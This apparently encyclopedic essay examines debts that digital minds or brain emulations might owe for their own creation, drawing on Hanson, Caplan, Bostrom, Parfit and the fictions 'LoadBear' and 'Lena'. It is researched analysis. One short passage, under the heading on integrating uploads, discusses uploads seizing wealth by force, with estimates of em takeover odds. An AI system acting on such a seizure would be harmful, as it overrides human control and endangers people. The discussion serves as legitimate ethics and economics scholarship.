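# Digital Minds Created in Debt for the Cost of Their Own Creation

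## What a debt for one's own creation is

A creation debt is a mind's obligation, from its first moment, to repay what someone spent on creating it. The debtor might owe money, labour or a share of later income. No such debt exists yet, because nobody has made a mind to order. The idea dates back at least to 1994, when the economist Robin Hanson supposed in *If Uploads Come First* that someone might lend a copied mind the price of its own brain and body. Humans have owed similar debts. Servants in colonial America worked for years to pay off an Atlantic crossing, and gradual-abolition laws in some northern states made the children of enslaved mothers work to repay the cost of their upbringing.

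### Digital minds, emulations and copies

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and has interests of its own, so that things can go well or badly for it. The online essay *Why digital minds could be a big deal* uses the term more loosely, to include any system for which there is enough evidence to justify some care as a precaution, whether or not it turns out to matter morally. The stronger sense is the relevant one for questions of debt, because a creditor can wrong a debtor only if the debtor has interests.

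A developer can create a digital mind by training a system from scratch, as companies now train language models, or engineers can copy a particular human being. Such a copy is called an emulation, "upload" or "em." In Hanson's outline, scientists first learn how each small unit of a brain, such as a cell or a synapse, responds to its inputs. They then take one person's brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run the assembled model on a computer. He compares this to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she understands the language it is written in.

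*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, and calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters for debt because if a woman agrees to pay for her own copying and the copying works, the copy remembers agreeing. A chatbot built from her letters would have no memory of agreeing, and the signature on the agreement would be someone else's.

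The original is the mind that someone duplicates, and the copy is the new mind that starts with the original's memories. The two are identical at the start and drift apart as their experiences differ. The original need not be biological. Mapping a brain down to its synapses currently requires chemically fixing and slicing it after death, so a first emulation may well be all that survives of the person scanned, and the original from which all later copies come. It is unsettled whether a copy is a second person or another instance of the same one, and Shulman and Bostrom (2020) leave the question open in a footnote to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. The answer matters because people routinely bind their own later selves but ordinarily have no power to bind anyone else.

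No digital mind known to be a person exists yet. For brain emulations, the obstacle is technical. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons lists the minimum a model would need: the wiring between neurons, some other cell types and systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model of any animal has all of these. The closest attempt at a human model was made in 2024 by researchers at Fudan University, who simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so about five minutes of brain time took ten hours to compute. The team also had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells. Schons still finds it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades.

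Trained systems raise a different doubt. They exist and talk fluently, but there is no agreed test of whether anything that matters is going on inside them. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that it is not obvious whether present AI systems are conscious to some degree. Asking the systems will not settle it because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, companies have commercial reasons to build products that act as if they had feelings, and different ones to train them to deny it.

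### Three costs

A digital mind costs money at three points, and only the first two belong in a creation debt.

The first is the one-off cost of scanning a brain or training a system. The price of mapping neurons gives a rough idea of the cost of scanning. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original map of a roundworm and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Schons thinks newer methods could map a whole mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion for the wiring alone. A first scan could therefore cost far more than any one worker could repay, though this figure is not a forecast, because prices may fall much further and human tissue may prove harder to trace.

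Making another copy is cheap by comparison. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a human brain would fit into about 100 terabytes, at one byte per synapse, and copying it means writing those data onto new hardware. Most of the cost of a copy is therefore likely to be the machine it will run on. Training can likewise be copied. In *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), one em learns a job and any number of copies start out knowing it.

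How much a given copy "cost" then depends on the bookkeeping. If the scan or training costs F, each copy with its first hardware costs c, and the creator makes n copies, an equal division charges each of them

F/n + c.

With F at $120 billion, a single copy would owe the whole sum, while each of a million copies would owe $120,000 plus its hardware. The copies have no say over n. A creditor who billed each of the million copies for the full scan could truthfully tell each one that this is what the scan cost, but would recover that cost a million times over.

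The third cost is that of running the mind, which requires processors, electricity and cooling for as long as the mind is active. Schons estimates that even a human-scale simulation with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU per hour, that is $40,000 an hour. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than supporting a human brain and body. It will still cost something, however, and the mind will stop running if nobody pays.

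A digital mind depends every hour on a machine that someone owns, and the owner may be its creditor. A bankrupt human can stop working, move in with a relative or live on charity, and she doesn't need her creditor's help to stay alive. Hanson writes of a copy that runs out of money being "evicted" from its brain and body. This need not be permanent, since the owner can save the mind's state and restart it later. The mind could also run more slowly to save money. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, according to Hanson's 2016 book, so running at a thousandth of human speed would cost about a thousandth as much, though the mind would earn very little. But the creditor may have no reason to be patient, because the hardware is valuable without the mind. Shulman and Bostrom foresee economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds and give their machines to more productive ones.

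Running costs also come out of the debtor's earnings first. Suppose a mind owes $100,000 at 5 per cent interest, earns $30,000 a year and needs $20,000 a year to run. It has $10,000 a year left for the creditor, half of which goes on interest at the start, and it clears the debt in about fourteen years. If its wage drops by one-sixth, to $25,000, the remaining $5,000 only covers the interest, and the debt never shrinks.

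### Three forms of the claim, and who might hold it

The simplest form is the fixed loan in that example, which has a sum, an interest rate and a repayment schedule. The debtor can choose her work and change employers, but she carries all the risk that her labour will lose value.

If the mind owes a fixed number of years of work instead of money, the creditor bears that risk. This arrangement is historically known as indenture. A creditor who kept the $10,000 annual surplus would recover the same $100,000, with interest, in the same fourteen years. If wages then fell, the creditor would take the loss and the mind would still leave on the agreed day. In exchange for that certainty, the mind gives up the choice of whom to work for and what work to do.

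A digital mind's contract also has to specify whether the term is measured in calendar time or in time as the mind experiences it. Hanson considers ems that run at a thousand times human speed. Such an em would experience a seven-year calendar term as seven thousand years, while a term of seven experienced years would end in less than three days. The effect is milder for loans, where interest that accrues by the calendar would seem very low to a fast mind.

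Under an income share, the creditor receives a percentage of whatever the mind earns for a set period, so both lose money when wages fall. The terms matter more than they would for a human graduate because the payments can take money the mind needs to keep running. If the share is one-fifth, the mind in the example pays $6,000 of a $30,000 income and keeps $4,000 after running costs. At $25,000 it has nothing left, and at any lower wage it can't cover its running costs. An income share for such a debtor therefore needs an income floor, set above the running cost, below which no payment is due. A cap on total payments protects a mind that turns out to earn a great deal.

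Any of these claims could belong to the original, who pays for a copy and expects the money back, or to an outside lender, an employer or the developer that trained the system. Hanson allowed for the money to come from the original or "any other source", and for deals closer to a joint investment than to a loan. The creditor's power over the debtor depends on who the creditor is. A bank with no stake in the hardware can sue for money, while an employer directs the debtor's daily work. A developer may control the machine, the saved copies and the training that shaped the debtor's wishes, and present law would treat the debtor as the developer's property. Creditors can also sell their claims, so a copy that first owes its original could later owe a stranger.

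Some writers think the creator should provide for the new mind rather than charge it for its creation. Bostrom and Shulman argue that an AI's developer, and whoever causes a particular instance of it to exist, must consider its welfare if it has moral status, and that regulation should prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives. In an earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom mention that if humans could produce babies every few minutes, the law might require would-be parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. Their stated concern is more the solvency of the welfare system than justice to the child, but such a bond would give a new mind an endowment, whereas a creation debt would make it start life owing money. A creator might also do both, guaranteeing several years of running costs while claiming back the price of the scan. A debtor with that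 guarantee would be in a much stronger position than one without it.

### Five questions for every case

A short set of terms for such debts already exists in fiction. The *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), by the online author DataPacRat, explains a licence under which strangers may run copies of a character named LoadBear. The licence rules out unreasonable "instantiation-debt" and requires that a copy have either a reasonable chance of paying off the debt or its freedom. It also forbids torture and guarantees contact with the outside world. The summary of these terms does not cover what a copy owns once it has paid, which is one of five points on which the imagined and historical cases differ.

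1. Who agreed? The debtor could not have agreed to a debt that began when she did. Her original may have agreed, or only her creator. She may endorse the debt afterwards, but the creator may have designed her to, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect even an AI as capable as a human adult.

2. What does the debtor owe, and what caps it? The sum might be the cost of one copy, a share of the scan or the whole of it. Without a cap, interest and unpaid running costs can make it grow faster than the debtor can work.

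3. How does the creditor enforce it? A court might order payment out of wages. A creditor who controls the hardware can slow the debtor down or switch her off without going to court.

4. How does it end? The debtor may pay in full, the term may run out, or the law may release her from what remains unpaid, which lawyers call discharge. Some debts end only with the debtor.

5. What does the debtor have at the end? Colonial servants could expect freedom dues, meaning goods, money or land when the term was over. A digital mind has more need of something similar, because her running costs continue after the last instalment. If she has no savings and no hardware of her own, she needs a wage or a new lender that same day.

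## Loans to new copies in Hanson's emulation economy

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She has no particular wish for more people like herself, but someone else has offered to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks she might plausibly agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. The copy could earn a lawyer's wage straight away, so he turns this into the question of whether its wages, plus the interest on any wealth it started with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

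Hanson then lets the copy's starting wealth fall below zero. If lawyers earn well above the minimum, a lawyer might agree to a copy that starts by owing the price of its own brain and body, because it could repay the loan and still be glad to exist. Hanson also allows for joint investment instead of a loan. An investor could then take, for example, four-fifths of whatever the copy earned above its minimum, and the copy would never fall into arrears.

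With an ordinary loan, the copy can afford to exist if

w − m ≥ R,

where w is its yearly wage, m is the lowest yearly income it would accept, including its running costs, and R is the yearly repayment. The lawyer estimates m by asking what she herself would put up with. Her answer does not settle whether she can bind the copy, or whether a life worth living excuses the terms on which it begins.

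### When the debt never shrinks

The following figures are invented for illustration. A copy owes 30,000 for its brain and body at 10 per cent interest a year. Its minimum income is 15,000, and everything it earns above that goes to the lender.

| Yearly wage | Paid to the lender each year | Interest in the first year | Time to clear the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | about 9.6 years |
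| 19,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | about 14.5 years |
| 18,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | never |
| 17,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | never; the debt reaches about 46,000 after ten years |

If D is the debt, r the interest rate and s the yearly surplus w − m, the time to clear the debt is

T = −ln(1 − rD/s) / ln(1 + r),

which has an answer only when s is greater than the yearly interest rD. A 5 per cent pay cut, from 20,000 to 19,000, adds about five years to the debt and 10,000 to the total repaid. A 10 per cent cut makes the debt permanent.

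Hanson's test would allow the permanent debt. Interest on savings adds to what a copy has to live on, so interest on a debt reduces it, and the test requires only that the remainder cover the minimum. A wage of 18,000 leaves enough, so the copy would have a life it considered worth living while paying 3,000 a year for as long as it lived. Hanson writes of the copy "paying back" its loan, so he probably has in mind a debt that ends, but the lawyer could approve a permanent one by the same reasoning.

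Interest on a loan accrues over calendar time, so it seems low to a mind that runs fast. But Hanson expects market rates to rise with the speed of uploads if faster workers can also increase their wealth faster. Interest would then keep pace with the time the copy experiences.

### Why copying pushes wages down

Raising and training a human lawyer takes about twenty years, but a copy of a trained lawyer can start work as soon as someone has paid for its hardware. While the wage is above m + R, another copy can pay for itself, and any upload who accepts Hanson's argument has reason to make one. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage a little. Copying stops when the wage has fallen to m + R and the next copy could not repay its loan.

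Hanson thinks a few uploads taking part would be enough to lower wages, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. The wage for contract lawyers would then fall to nearly the lowest that any one of them would accept. Many existing lawyers would lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rose, and a large fraction of those employed might be copies of one woman. In trades where no upload has any training, lenders could finance copies who intended to learn the job.

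The wage at which copying stops also depends on the length of the loan. In the example, repaying the 30,000 over ten years takes about 4,900 a year, so copying stops at a wage of about 19,900. Repaying it over twenty years takes about 3,500 a year, so copying stops at about 18,500. Lenders who compete by offering longer terms therefore push the wage towards 18,000, at which copies would never finish repaying their loans.

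Copies that borrowed early face a further danger, because Hanson expects computers to keep getting cheaper. Suppose a copy borrows 30,000 when the wage is 20,000. After three years it has paid 15,000 and still owes about 23,400. The price of a brain and body then halves to 15,000. A new copy can clear that smaller debt in about 14.5 years on a wage of 17,000, so new copies keep arriving until the wage falls to that level. The older copy can now pay its lender only 2,000 a year, which is less than the roughly 2,340 it owes in interest, so its debt begins to grow even though it has never missed a payment.

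Competition would also push down m, the minimum itself. Hanson predicts that investors would look for the few capable people with the most "extreme and pliable" values, because they would be the most likely to repay. He says someone might also try to change values directly, with drugs or even torture, and rerun the experiment from a saved state until it worked. He does not advocate this, but he expects somebody would do it if it were effective. The lawyer's idea of a tolerable life was the copy's main protection against a bad loan, but a lender who can choose among thousands of originals will choose one who considers a very modest life tolerable.

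A family of copies could, however, agree to limit its numbers and sell its labour above cost, much as software companies recover the cost of writing a program. Hanson thinks some families would therefore decide centrally how many copies to make. Their members could repay their loans more easily, but would give up the freedom to copy themselves.

### The later wage formula

While he was writing *The Age of Em*, Hanson gave a fuller account of wages in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. Once factories can make hardware for ems quickly, he said, the wage for each type of job must fall to

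h + C/n + e.

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, C is the cost of training one em for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and e is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for the work. The last term is needed because a family with no rivals could demand more.

Each copy's share of the cost of scanning and training shrinks as the number of copies grows. Training happens once and wages arrive every year, so the copies would spread their small shares over their working lives. If a creditor charged every copy for the whole course of training, the market wage could never cover the debt.

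In this version the em rents its hardware, so it doesn't need to borrow a large sum for a brain, but it also never finishes paying for one. The contract lawyer's copy owns its machine once it has repaid its loan, and it then earns more than its minimum for as long as wages have to cover newer copies' repayments. How much this advantage is worth depends on how long the machine lasts. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects equipment to become less durable as the economy speeds up, so a copy might finish paying for its brain at about the time it needs another.

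### Where the repayments go

As copies multiply, ordinary humans lose most of their ability to earn a wage. Hanson argued in 1994 that almost everyone could still be better off, because total wealth would rise and loan repayments would pass some of it to ordinary people. They would gain more as investors than they lost as workers if most of them held shares in the firms that lent to uploads, in about the same proportion as their other assets, and if a large enough fraction of upload wages went to repayments. In the example above, a copy earning 20,000 pays a quarter of its wage to the lender.

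Hanson makes this conditional on strong competition between uploads and on laws that leave investors fairly free, including to lend to a whole family of copies or to penalise the family of a deliberate defaulter. People must also own the shares before their wages collapse. He suggests letting them exchange fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, but he worries that many will not bother and will later ask politicians to fix the mistake. If politicians must act, he would rather they taxed uploads than banned them. He admits in a note that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

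Human investors do best when copies hand over a large part of their pay in loan repayments, while those copies live on the least they would accept. Hanson replies that highly copied uploads prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one, just as parents today prefer the expense of children to the leisure of not having them. But parents bear much of that expense themselves, whereas in the lawyer's case the original keeps her possessions and the copy pays for its own creation.

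### Clans and short-lived copies

The individual borrower matters less in *The Age of Em* than in Hanson's earlier writing. Hanson calls all the copies of one human a "clan", and he expects ems to trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins. The clan therefore becomes a unit of finance and liability, and also negotiates wages. An em with a thousand near-identical relatives who know how it works and share responsibility for its debts would be much easier to lend to than a stranger.

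Clan finance also suits "spurs", the short-lived copies that Hanson predicts would do most of the work. A spur starts at the beginning of a working day and ends or retires by the close of it. Hanson told io9 that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much hardware per hour of work as an em that works for eight hours and then rests for sixteen, because the resting em needs hardware for the whole day. A spur has no later career in which to earn money for repayment, so someone else must cover the cost of making it. This would presumably be the em it was copied from or the clan, and for them it would be an ordinary business expense. A personal creation debt makes sense only for the minority of ems who live long enough to repay one.

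Hanson writes that many legal regimes are possible for these longer-lived ems. The main point for his forecast is that employers create ems for jobs worth a few times the cost of the hardware. He estimates that once scans of about 1,000 people are competing for jobs, and there are 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities. He adds that ems with a veto over further copies would feel more strongly that their existence was their own.

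Hanson does not rule out slavery, but he expects low wages to remove most of the profit from it. His blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* on Overcoming Bias gives an example. If an em costs $10 a year to create but the market wage is $100, many people will be tempted to run slaves on secret computers. If the wage falls close to the cost, they would gain little by doing so.

This argument implies a limit on debt as well as slavery, since slave owners and lenders both profit from the difference between what an em produces and what it costs to keep. A new em cannot repay a loan if that difference is close to zero, and a difference large enough to support repayments is also large enough to attract an enslaver, who can take the part a free em would have kept and continue taking it after a loan would have ended. A reader of *The Future of Slavery*, another post on Overcoming Bias, added that supervision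 also costs money. If ems produce only 0.1 per cent more than their subsistence, a guard who costs 0.1 per cent of an em uses up the whole profit.

In a comment on Overcoming Bias some time after the book appeared, Hanson wrote that his best guess was that ems would be "free though perhaps indebted", but that he could not make a strong prediction from theory.

### Caplan's argument that ems would be slaves

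Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks that most ems would not be free in any useful sense. In a critical review on Econlib in June 2016, he asked why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" humans they could find, such as humble workaholics content to serve, and threaten them with pain. Hanson had written in the book that employers today almost never use pain, which suggests that it motivates workers in advanced jobs poorly. Caplan answered that free workers would quit if employers used pain. He thinks the fear of execution powerfully motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit.

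Hanson challenged Caplan to check random pages of *The Age of Em*, and Caplan judged that about 80 per cent of what he found was wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson tallied the same verdicts and got 63 per cent. Caplan objected to the book's passages on wealth, arguing that humans would keep all the wealth because "ems own nothing." If an em can own nothing, it cannot owe anything either, and its creator does not need a loan contract because he already has everything it produces. The contract lawyer's copy can be a debtor only if the law lets it own its wages.

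On Econlib in July 2016, Caplan argued that most people would not see ems as human, and neither would their legal systems. Humans would also control which brains they copied and the conditions in which the copies woke up, so without moral or legal barriers the creators would treat the copies however suited their own interests. In his view, an employer's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that he does not know how much they can do. Copying removes that reason, because the employer can make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, measure what they achieve and then demand the same from all the others on pain of torture. Caplan sees little reason for this control to weaken later, since kinder treatment would cost more as the number of ems grew, and ems bred for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

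He claims only that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". In another post on Econlib (2016), he predicted that people would treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like video game characters. He also doubts that ems would be conscious, so he calls his scenario a great outcome, with humans rich and safe and nobody suffering. If ems are conscious, the scenario he predicts would involve slavery on an enormous scale.

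### Hanson's replies

Hanson's first answer, in *Caplan on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, is that he never claimed ems would be free, only that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be slaves. He argues that most people in history were not slaves, even under strong competition, and that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine and physical labour. He thinks the best comparison for ems is with the few hundred most productive people alive today, and doubts that anyone could get better work out of those people by torturing them.

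Hanson went into more detail in *The Future of Slavery*, where he treats control over a person's actions, income and pain as separate rights that an owner can combine in four ways. Under "full control", the owner holds all of them and threatens pain to force particular actions, as on a galley or a cotton plantation. Under the "mixed" arrangement, the slave decides many details of the work and keeps some of the income. Historically, this was more common in complex jobs and sometimes let slaves buy their freedom. Under "debt", a person must pay off a loan but can mostly choose her own job and home. Under "ransom", the owner sells the rights back to the person and her associates, often in return for a new debt.

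Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, and complex jobs suit the looser arrangements. He doubts that slavery would make those arrangements much more productive, because it hurts motivation, and he concludes that "debt should be good enough." He points out that an em who becomes poor can run more slowly and stay free, whereas the poorest people in earlier societies often became slaves. He concedes that full control would probably be more efficient for some em jobs. If the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill all of those jobs.

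The history in that post is less reliable than its economics. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of its statements were wrong and others open to dispute. The post puts slaves at about 10 per cent of the population in the American South, for example, but in the 1860 census about a third of people in the slave states were enslaved. Hanson's own evidence also weakens the contrast between debt and slavery. He estimates that 0.3 per cent of the world's population is in slavery today, mostly in forms of debt bondage, and notes that people have become slaves because they failed to repay loans. An em could start with an ordinary loan and end up under full control without anyone planning it.

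Hanson answers Caplan's claim about sympathy by pointing to how the first ems would be made. Early scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will, as he argues in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias. In his scenario they are well-paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. This gives the first generation some bargaining power. Later ems have less, because a creator can copy an existing em without destroying a brain or finding another volunteer, and because Hanson expects scans of promising young children soon afterwards.

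Peter McCluskey, a reader of Econlib, disputed the step about information. If a human owner checks on his workers once a day, an ordinary em will experience about three or four years between inspections, roughly as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries. He argued that slavery did not usually work well under such conditions, and that a company that tried to keep close human control would lose to one that gave its em managers more discretion.

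If Caplan is right about information, however, his point also applies to lenders. A lender who does not know how much a copy can earn has to leave it some margin in case of error. After testing a few dozen identical copies, the lender could set repayments that leave the other copies only the minimum they need. Those copies would be legally free but would not benefit from it until the loan ended.

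The dispute depends mainly on whether the law would recognise ems as people, which neither economist can determine from economics. Hanson's argument that debt would be good enough rests on what is profitable for the creditor, so it would not protect an em in a job where full control is more profitable.

### The case for integrating uploads

In 1994, Hanson had given a different reason for treating uploads as people. He asked what would happen if they took over by force, refused to repay their loans and seized other capital, and compared this to today's children refusing to repay their student loans, or short people killing all the tall people one night. Many groups could take over if they coordinated, but they rarely try, because their members have friends on the other side and fear they might be the next victims. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, and slaves have often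 rebelled.

Hanson concludes that humans would be safest if uploads lived and worked among them and used the same institutions to borrow and trade. He thinks it would be especially unwise to tax uploads very heavily or to treat them as property. For a lender, this means a loan is safest when the borrower has something to lose if the legal system collapses. A copy with savings has much more reason to defend the courts that enforce its debt than a copy that only ever pays interest.

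Caplan objected to a similar argument in *The Age of Em*. He wrote on Econlib that ems would live through thousands of years in one human year, so even a 0.5 per cent chance in each em generation that they would seize human wealth comes to about 40 per cent per human year. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered only "a reasonable hope". After a public debate with Caplan in October 2016, Hanson clarified in a comment on Econlib (2016) that he had meant there was at most a 30 per cent chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation.

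### Bostrom's willing slaves

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Voluntary slavery, casual death", Nick Bostrom considers workers who might be much like slaves without literally being slaves. According to *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, he suggests selection might favour minds that like being in that position. He also expects people would often find it convenient to make a copy for a task and then turn it off. He does not assume such workers would be happy, since selection might favour people who enjoy work, but it is not clear that happiness makes anyone work harder.

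In the reading group's discussion, a reader suggested that employers might select workers who would donate everything they earned. Hanson replied that wages near subsistence would leave little to donate. He also insisted that a low wage is "just not like being a slave", since most people in history were poor and did not live as slaves do. Another reader asked what the difference was, given that the poor must work for others to survive. Hanson replied that most of the poor in history had not been employees.

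That reply fits a peasant better than an indebted em, because a peasant with a plot of land can feed herself without an employer. An indebted em may be free to change employers, which is a real advantage over a slave, but it has to cover its running costs and repayments, so it cannot go without an employer for long unless it has savings.

According to another comment in the same discussion, some people would agree to be copied with almost no assurances about what happened to the copy, because they would not regard the copy as themselves. This is a weakness in the contract lawyer's test. Hanson's lawyer turns down a loan that would make her copy's life not worth living only because she cares how that life goes. An original who did not care could accept any terms, and a lender looking for cheap labour would have good reason to seek out such a person.

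## When the person who was copied signs for the copy

The original can agree to the terms of a copy's creation debt in advance. The *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, DataPacRat's fictional licence, sets out such terms in unusual detail. LoadBear, a man whose brain is frozen after he dies in 2028, is scanned in 2037 by arrangement of a society of enthusiasts. By 2040, when the story takes place, 2,387 copies of him are running. They let anyone download and run the first scan because they want at least one LoadBear to survive indefinitely and think widespread backups are the best protection.

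### The LoadBear licence and its prices

The licence promises a copy a reasonable chance to repay or its freedom. It also requires the person who starts the copy to give it uncensored contact with at least one outside body, such as the government of Canada or the LoadBears' own network. She needs the copy's permission to roll it back to an earlier saved state. She also needs its permission to edit its mind, unless a recognised third party confirms that the edit is necessary. An agreement the copy makes while drunk does not count. She may run the copy slowly, or pause and store it when she no longer wants it, but she should charge no interest and expect no payments during a pause.

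She also may not charge the debt to other LoadBears. Most clans in the story are liable for the debts of all their members. They can do this because they control who makes new copies. The LoadBears gave up that control, so if they were liable for one another, any stranger could run up debts in their name. If a creditor tries to make the others pay, her own copy will consider itself free and regard its debts as hers.

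A new copy has not agreed to these terms. It wakes up with LoadBear's memories up to his death, which came years before the running copies issued the licence. A prepared script tells it that it is now an em and that the licence applies. Before he died, LoadBear left instructions for the scan and publicly promised to try to respect other people's rights, but neither amounts to taking out a loan. The copies who wrote the terms closely resemble him and have good reason to protect him, but it is doubtful that they can borrow in his name, just as a twin brother could not.

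In the story, enough memory to hold LoadBear's mind costs about $20,000, the processors to run him at human speed cost $60, and power costs $2,000 for each year he experiences. Renting a machine instead costs about $7,000 a year, or at least $1.60 for each hour he works. The scan is free, so a copy on a rented machine would start with almost no creation debt. The debt becomes large only if the creditor buys the hardware and bills the copy for it.

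In a guide for freed copies, one LoadBear advises them to charge at least $2 an hour. The table shows what that wage would mean for a copy that owes $20,060 for its hardware, assuming 5 per cent interest.

| How the copy runs | Hours worked a year | Left after paying for power | Time to clear the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, with sleep-reducing software | 4,380 | $6,760 | about 3.3 years |
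| Human speed, without the software | 2,184 | $2,368 | about 11 years |
| A tenth of human speed, with the software | 438 | $676 | never |

The copy may refuse the software, but it will then stay in debt more than three times as long. The last row shows a gap in the licence. Under its terms, interest should stop if the creditor pauses the copy, but not if she slows it down, and at a tenth of human speed the copy can't earn enough to cover the first year's interest of $1,003. The promise of a reasonable chance to repay ought to prevent this, if someone enforces it.

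Even the three-year loan is safe only as long as wages don't fall. In his notes to the story, DataPacRat expects computers to become so cheap that renting a LoadBear costs $0.19 per working hour by 2045. Suppose the copy can always charge a quarter more than the rental price, and power gets cheaper at the rate in the notes. Its total future earnings after paying for power would then be about $19,600, so it could never repay $20,060, even without interest. It could repay a debt of $10,000 within two years, before its wage fell too far.

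The licence depends mostly on the copies refusing to work for anyone who breaks it. A LoadBear whose creditor cuts off his outside contact will consider himself free and try to move to another server, but the creditor controls the machine and could delete him first. In the story, 182 copies have stopped reporting to their network. The police have rescued twenty copies from a human trafficking ring, which had altered them hoping to rent out copies that could not report its crimes.

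### "Lena" and the loss of control

In "Lena" (2021), a short story by the British author qntm, the original's consent protects his copies only for a while. The story is written as an encyclopedia article about the first executable scan of a human brain. Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, agrees to the scan in 2031. For many years, research groups get duplicates only with his permission or that of an organisation he founded. Then unauthorised copies spread, and when he tries to stop them, American courts decide that he has no right to control how others use the scan. He comes to want every copy deleted, while operators run enormous numbers of them, often for menial work.

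Acevedo's copies have no debt to work off, so no amount of work will free them. His permission protected them only while he controlled the scan. When he lost that control, the copies had no rights of their own. LoadBear's terms are better in this respect because they give the copy itself something to demand and someone outside to tell.

The operators still use Acevedo's original willingness. He went into the scanner in good spirits, expecting to help with research, so his copies wake up eager to cooperate. They work best if the operator tells them it is 2033, so that they can still believe they are taking part in the early experiments. His consent makes the copies easier to use but does not limit what anyone may do to them.

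Qntm later published an essay called "'Lena' Isn't about Uploading". *A Literary Analysis of "Lena" from an AI Perspective* (2023) agrees with him about the story's themes, and its references include a report in *Time* on the $2-an-hour workers who made ChatGPT safer. Customers seldom see such workers or hear about their terms. LoadBear's demand for outside contact deals with this problem.

### The case that consent carries over

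Suppose a woman agrees on Monday that her copy will repay $10,000, and engineers scan her on Tuesday. The copy wakes up remembering the negotiation, her reasons for agreeing and the signing, so it can hardly complain that it wasn't asked. If she also expected that she might wake up as either the original or the copy, she had as much reason as any other borrower to read the terms carefully.

Philosophers have studied a similar situation, called fission, in which one person divides into two. In the usual example, surgeons transplant each half of a brain into a separate body. *Fission and Personal Identity over Time* (Merricks 1997) quotes the three outcomes Derek Parfit considered: the person does not survive, survives as one of the two, or survives as both. Parfit rejected all three. He thought that some questions about identity have no true answer, and that identity is not what matters in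 survival.

Parfit held that relation R is what matters in survival. The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* define it as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. It links a person to someone who carries on her memories, intentions and character. If she has two successors, she can't be identical with both, because they are different people, but she can stand in relation R to each.

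Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, imagines someone whose brain is about to divide. She could take a pill that destroys one half, so that only one successor survives. If identity were what mattered, she would have a reason to take it, since she would then survive in the ordinary way. Pummer thinks she has no self-interested reason to take it, because dividing is at least as good as ordinary survival. If he is right, and copying is enough like division, the signer should worry about her copy's debt as she would about her own.

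That gives her a reason to negotiate well, but it doesn't show that her promise binds the copy. Pummer's article is about punishment, and many people hold, as John Locke did, that only the person who did the deed can deserve punishment. Applying the same rule to debts would be absurd, because a woman could borrow $50,000, divide in two the next day and leave the lender with nobody to collect from, even though both of her successors remembered spending the money.

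The philosopher Jeff Sebo rejects the rule in its general form. In *time slice agency and moral responsibility* (2015), he argues that we can be open to criticism or liable for a past act without being the same agent who did it. He treats responsibility for one's own past like responsibility for what other people do. On this view, a copy could inherit an obligation even if it is a new person. But people are usually liable for someone else's act only if they have a further connection to it, such as having helped with it or shared in the proceeds, so remembering the act may not be enough.

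David Lewis's account of fission, which Pummer also discusses, helps the lender more. Lewis thought that two people were there all along, sharing one body until they separated. On that view, the original and the copy both signed on Monday, and each is keeping her own promise. Strangely, the number of people who signed then depends on how many copies someone makes later. If the lender runs a thousand copies, a thousand and one people signed.

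It is also unclear how much each of them owes. Pummer imagines a murderer who reforms and then divides into two men, Lefty and Righty. If only one of them had survived, he would deserve the full punishment. It seems that what one man deserves should not depend on whether another exists. So if both survive, both deserve the full punishment, and division has doubled the total. Pummer shows that three plausible beliefs conflict here: that wrongdoers deserve punishment, that what one person deserves does not depend on whether other people exist, and that dividing someone cannot increase the total punishment deserved.

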